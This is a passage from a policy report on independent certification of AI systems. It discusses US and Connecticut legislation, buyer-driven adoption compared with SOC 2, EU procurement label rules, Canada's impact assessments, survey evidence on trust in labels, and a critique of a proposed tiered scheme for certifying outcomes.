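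The two kinds of check overlap in places. Both need records of what a model did, people with the authority to stop it, and tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests. AIUC-1 covers a little of each, with requirements on biased outputs and on help with weapons of mass destruction. But someone good at finding dangerous chemistry in a model's answers may know nothing about employment discrimination.

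In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials can spend up to a month checking a leading AI model for dangers to national security before it goes on the market. Developers can decline to take part, according to a report in Newsday.

### Proposals for outside assessment in American law

American lawmakers and advocates have made many other proposals for outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology divides them into state and federal legislation, executive actions, and plans from industry. It warns that people disagree about which risks matter most, and that it is hard to predict how customers will use or misuse a system. If a law requires "an independent assessment" without naming the risk and the use to be assessed, the assessor has to choose both.

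In June 2026 Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed HB 5222, which creates a pilot programme for "independent verification organizations" to assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives set by the state. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for independent certification, includes the law among its examples.

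That division of work is one answer to the dispute over who should choose the values behind a certificate. Elected officials set the objectives, and private specialists check whether a system meets them. It could still fail if the objectives are vague, because each organisation would then have to interpret them itself, or if developers can choose the most lenient organisation. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would address the second problem at the federal level by assigning auditors.

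### When buyers insist

Buyers can require a certificate even when no law does. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the data security framework SOC 2, which was voluntary until large companies began to demand it from suppliers who wanted their contracts. The researchers expect that certificates for trustworthy AI could spread in the same way.

The comparison with SOC 2 is encouraging but incomplete, because buyers have less reason to ask about fairness than about security. A company whose supplier leaks its data faces angry customers and legal costs itself, so it has good reason to ask for a SOC 2 report. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants, most of the harm falls on them, and they are not party to the contract. The employer loses some good candidates but may never find out. Purchasing departments will probably ask first for certificates covering security and reliability,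 and ask about fairness mainly when a law or a scandal gives them a reason.

Public authorities could be an exception, since they answer to the people their systems affect. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, they may require a label as proof that a product has particular characteristics, but only under certain conditions:

- The label's criteria relate to what the authority is buying.
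- The criteria are objectively verifiable and do not discriminate.
- The scheme owner developed them through an open process in which interested groups could take part.
- Any interested company can obtain the label.
- The bidder had no decisive influence over the criteria.

The authority must also accept equivalent labels. Some AI ethics schemes would have difficulty meeting these conditions. A label open only to members may not count as available to everyone, and an assessor's judgement that a risk is "acceptable" may not be objectively verifiable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's general procedures, which may have little to do with the product in a particular tender.

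Canada's federal government relies on disclosure instead of a certificate. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that ATB tried, before putting an automated decision system into use. They must publish the results, and higher-impact systems also need peer review. The department answers the questionnaire itself, so the score is not independent evidence, but anyone can read the answers and challenge them, which few private certificates allow.

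Many governments can't yet check much about AI systems themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries, up to August 2026. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The review concerns advanced AI and its risks, so it offers little direct evidence about ethics certificates, but a government that can't evaluate AI systems will also have trouble judging the private bodies that offer to do it.

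### Do labels change what people think or do?

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 about low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. A certification label raised people's stated trust and their willingness to use the AI in both cases, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well a system performed.

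This is good evidence that people like the idea of a label. But the respondents only said they were willing to use a system, and did not have to pay more for a certified product or give up a more convenient one. People may also notice a label more when a researcher asks about it than when it sits at the bottom of a website.

Consumers also care who issues the certificate. Blösser and Weihrauch (2023), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, used an online experiment to compare certifiers in four areas where AI makes decisions. Consumers approved of non-profit certifiers more than for-profit ones, and of government most of all. Accounting firms and inspection companies do much of the certification work, so the most common arrangement may not be the one the public would choose. Like the label survey, the experiment measured approval, not purchases.

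Papakonstantinou and colleagues collect several surveys that show a demand for reassurance. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of Americans and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would build and use AI responsibly. In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% expected companies that were stronger on responsible AI to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had in-house expertise, and 14%, or about eight people, rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. These figures suggest that investors could use outside help, but they do not show that investors would invest in a company because it had a certificate.

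To measure behaviour, researchers could work with an online shop for business software, show a label to a random half of its visitors and count the purchases in each half. Such trials need many more people than surveys do. If 10% of visitors normally buy a product and a label raises this to 12%, the researchers would need about 3,800 visitors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

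### Trust that a system has earned

Even a large effect on purchases would not show that a label was useful, because people may trust it when they shouldn't. Suppose 40% of employers would try a hiring tool without a label and 60% would try one with a label. As in the earlier example of leniency, a careful certifier and a lenient one both label 95% of the tools that meet the criteria, but the careful one labels 20% of the others and the lenient one 60%. If 60 of every 100 tools on the market meet the criteria, the results are:

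| | Careful certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who try a tool that meets the criteria | 59% | 59% |
| Employers who try a tool that does not | 44% | 52% |
| Difference in favour of good tools | 15 points | 7 points |
| Average for all tools | 53% | 56% |

The difference in the third row equals the label's effect on employers (20 points) multiplied by the gap between the shares of good and bad tools that get the label. For the careful certifier, that is 20 × (0.95 − 0.20), or 15 points. The lenient certifier would look better in a study that measured only how many employers tried the tools, although its label does less than half as much to steer employers towards good ones.

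A better experiment would therefore include systems whose quality the researchers already know and check whether the label helps people choose among them. It should also test what people think the label means. A shopper may reasonably take "certified ethical AI" to mean that someone measured the system's fairness, even if the assessor only read the company's policies. Online privacy seals show the risk of relying on a label, since Edelman found that sites with a seal were on average less trustworthy than sites without one.

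### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think certification should focus on what AI systems do for people after release. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results that outsiders can verify. Car buyers, they point out, rely on safety standards and tests rather than the dealer's account of how carefully the factory worked, and someone keeps track of accidents once the car is on the road.

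Their argument has three parts. First, buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, so careful work earns no premium, a problem known as the market for lemons. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve this, because publishing a system's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to people who might sue, and a company can avoid that by keeping quiet. Second, most evaluations examine a model before release, although the results also depend on who uses it and how. Third, nearly all the available measures concern harm, so once a system meets the minimum, nobody asks whether it does enough good to justify its risks.

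To support this, the researchers compared ten existing instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance but gave it no credit for impact or for sending a signal to the market. IEEE CertifAIEd got a partial score on both. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, got a strong score for its market signal. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

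Some of the scores are debatable. Companies advertise their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates enthusiastically, so it seems odd to say the standard sends no signal, even if buyers often misread it. The EU AI Act scores strong on assurance, although providers may assess most listed high-risk uses themselves. The finding about benefit is more convincing because it depends on what the instruments require, not on a judgement of how well they work.

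The Digital Trust Council's paper proposes an independent certification scheme with several tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already have, and the higher ones would require progressively stronger proof of good outcomes. An AI system could enter at the lowest tier while its provider collected long-term evidence. The council borrows from medicine, which ranks evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials, and from LEED, a rating system for green buildings that awards points in several areas. Because the council wants this kind of scheme to exist, its answers to objections deserve close scrutiny.

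**Companies may lack the means to measure outcomes.** Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify them. This answers the objection only for the lowest tier, because much of that material describes models and internal processes, which the researchers find inadequate as evidence elsewhere in the paper. For example, a log of how a hiring tool ranked 3,000 applicants doesn't record whether the employer ended up with better staff or whether more people got a fair chance.

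To show that, a company would need a comparison. It might introduce the tool in ten randomly chosen branches and not in ten others, then compare whom they hired and how the new employees were doing a year later. By then the supplier might have replaced the model. The first customers would also have to buy without outcome evidence, because that evidence can only come from using the tool.

**Regulation may be more legitimate than private certification.** The researchers agree that law has more authority and power. They see certification as a third layer, after law, which sets the minimum, and standards, which explain it in technical terms. Certifiers then check individual systems. Certification can also start while legislators are still at work, and Europe's postponed deadlines support this argument. But if official committees needed more than three years to produce a first standard, a private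 council that wants comparable measures of benefit for every kind of AI may not be much faster.

The objection the researchers take most seriously is that buyers may not care about certificates. They concede that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions, and propose building certificates into purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation. This is probably right, but it makes the scheme's success depend on decisions by people outside it. It also makes mistakes more serious, since companies have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor when a certificate determines their insurance prices.

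Certifiers would also need to decide what counts as a benefit. A hiring tool that halves the time recruiters spend on each vacancy benefits the employer, while applicants may care more about getting an explanation or a second look. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the communities that a system serves to help define its benefits. That is a better starting point than asking the supplier, but communities disagree too, and certifiers would have to turn those disagreements into a score for a tiered certificate. Under a points system like LEED's, high marks for convenience could also offset poor treatment of a minority. The minimum standard on risk that the researchers call for would prevent this only if it covered fairness.
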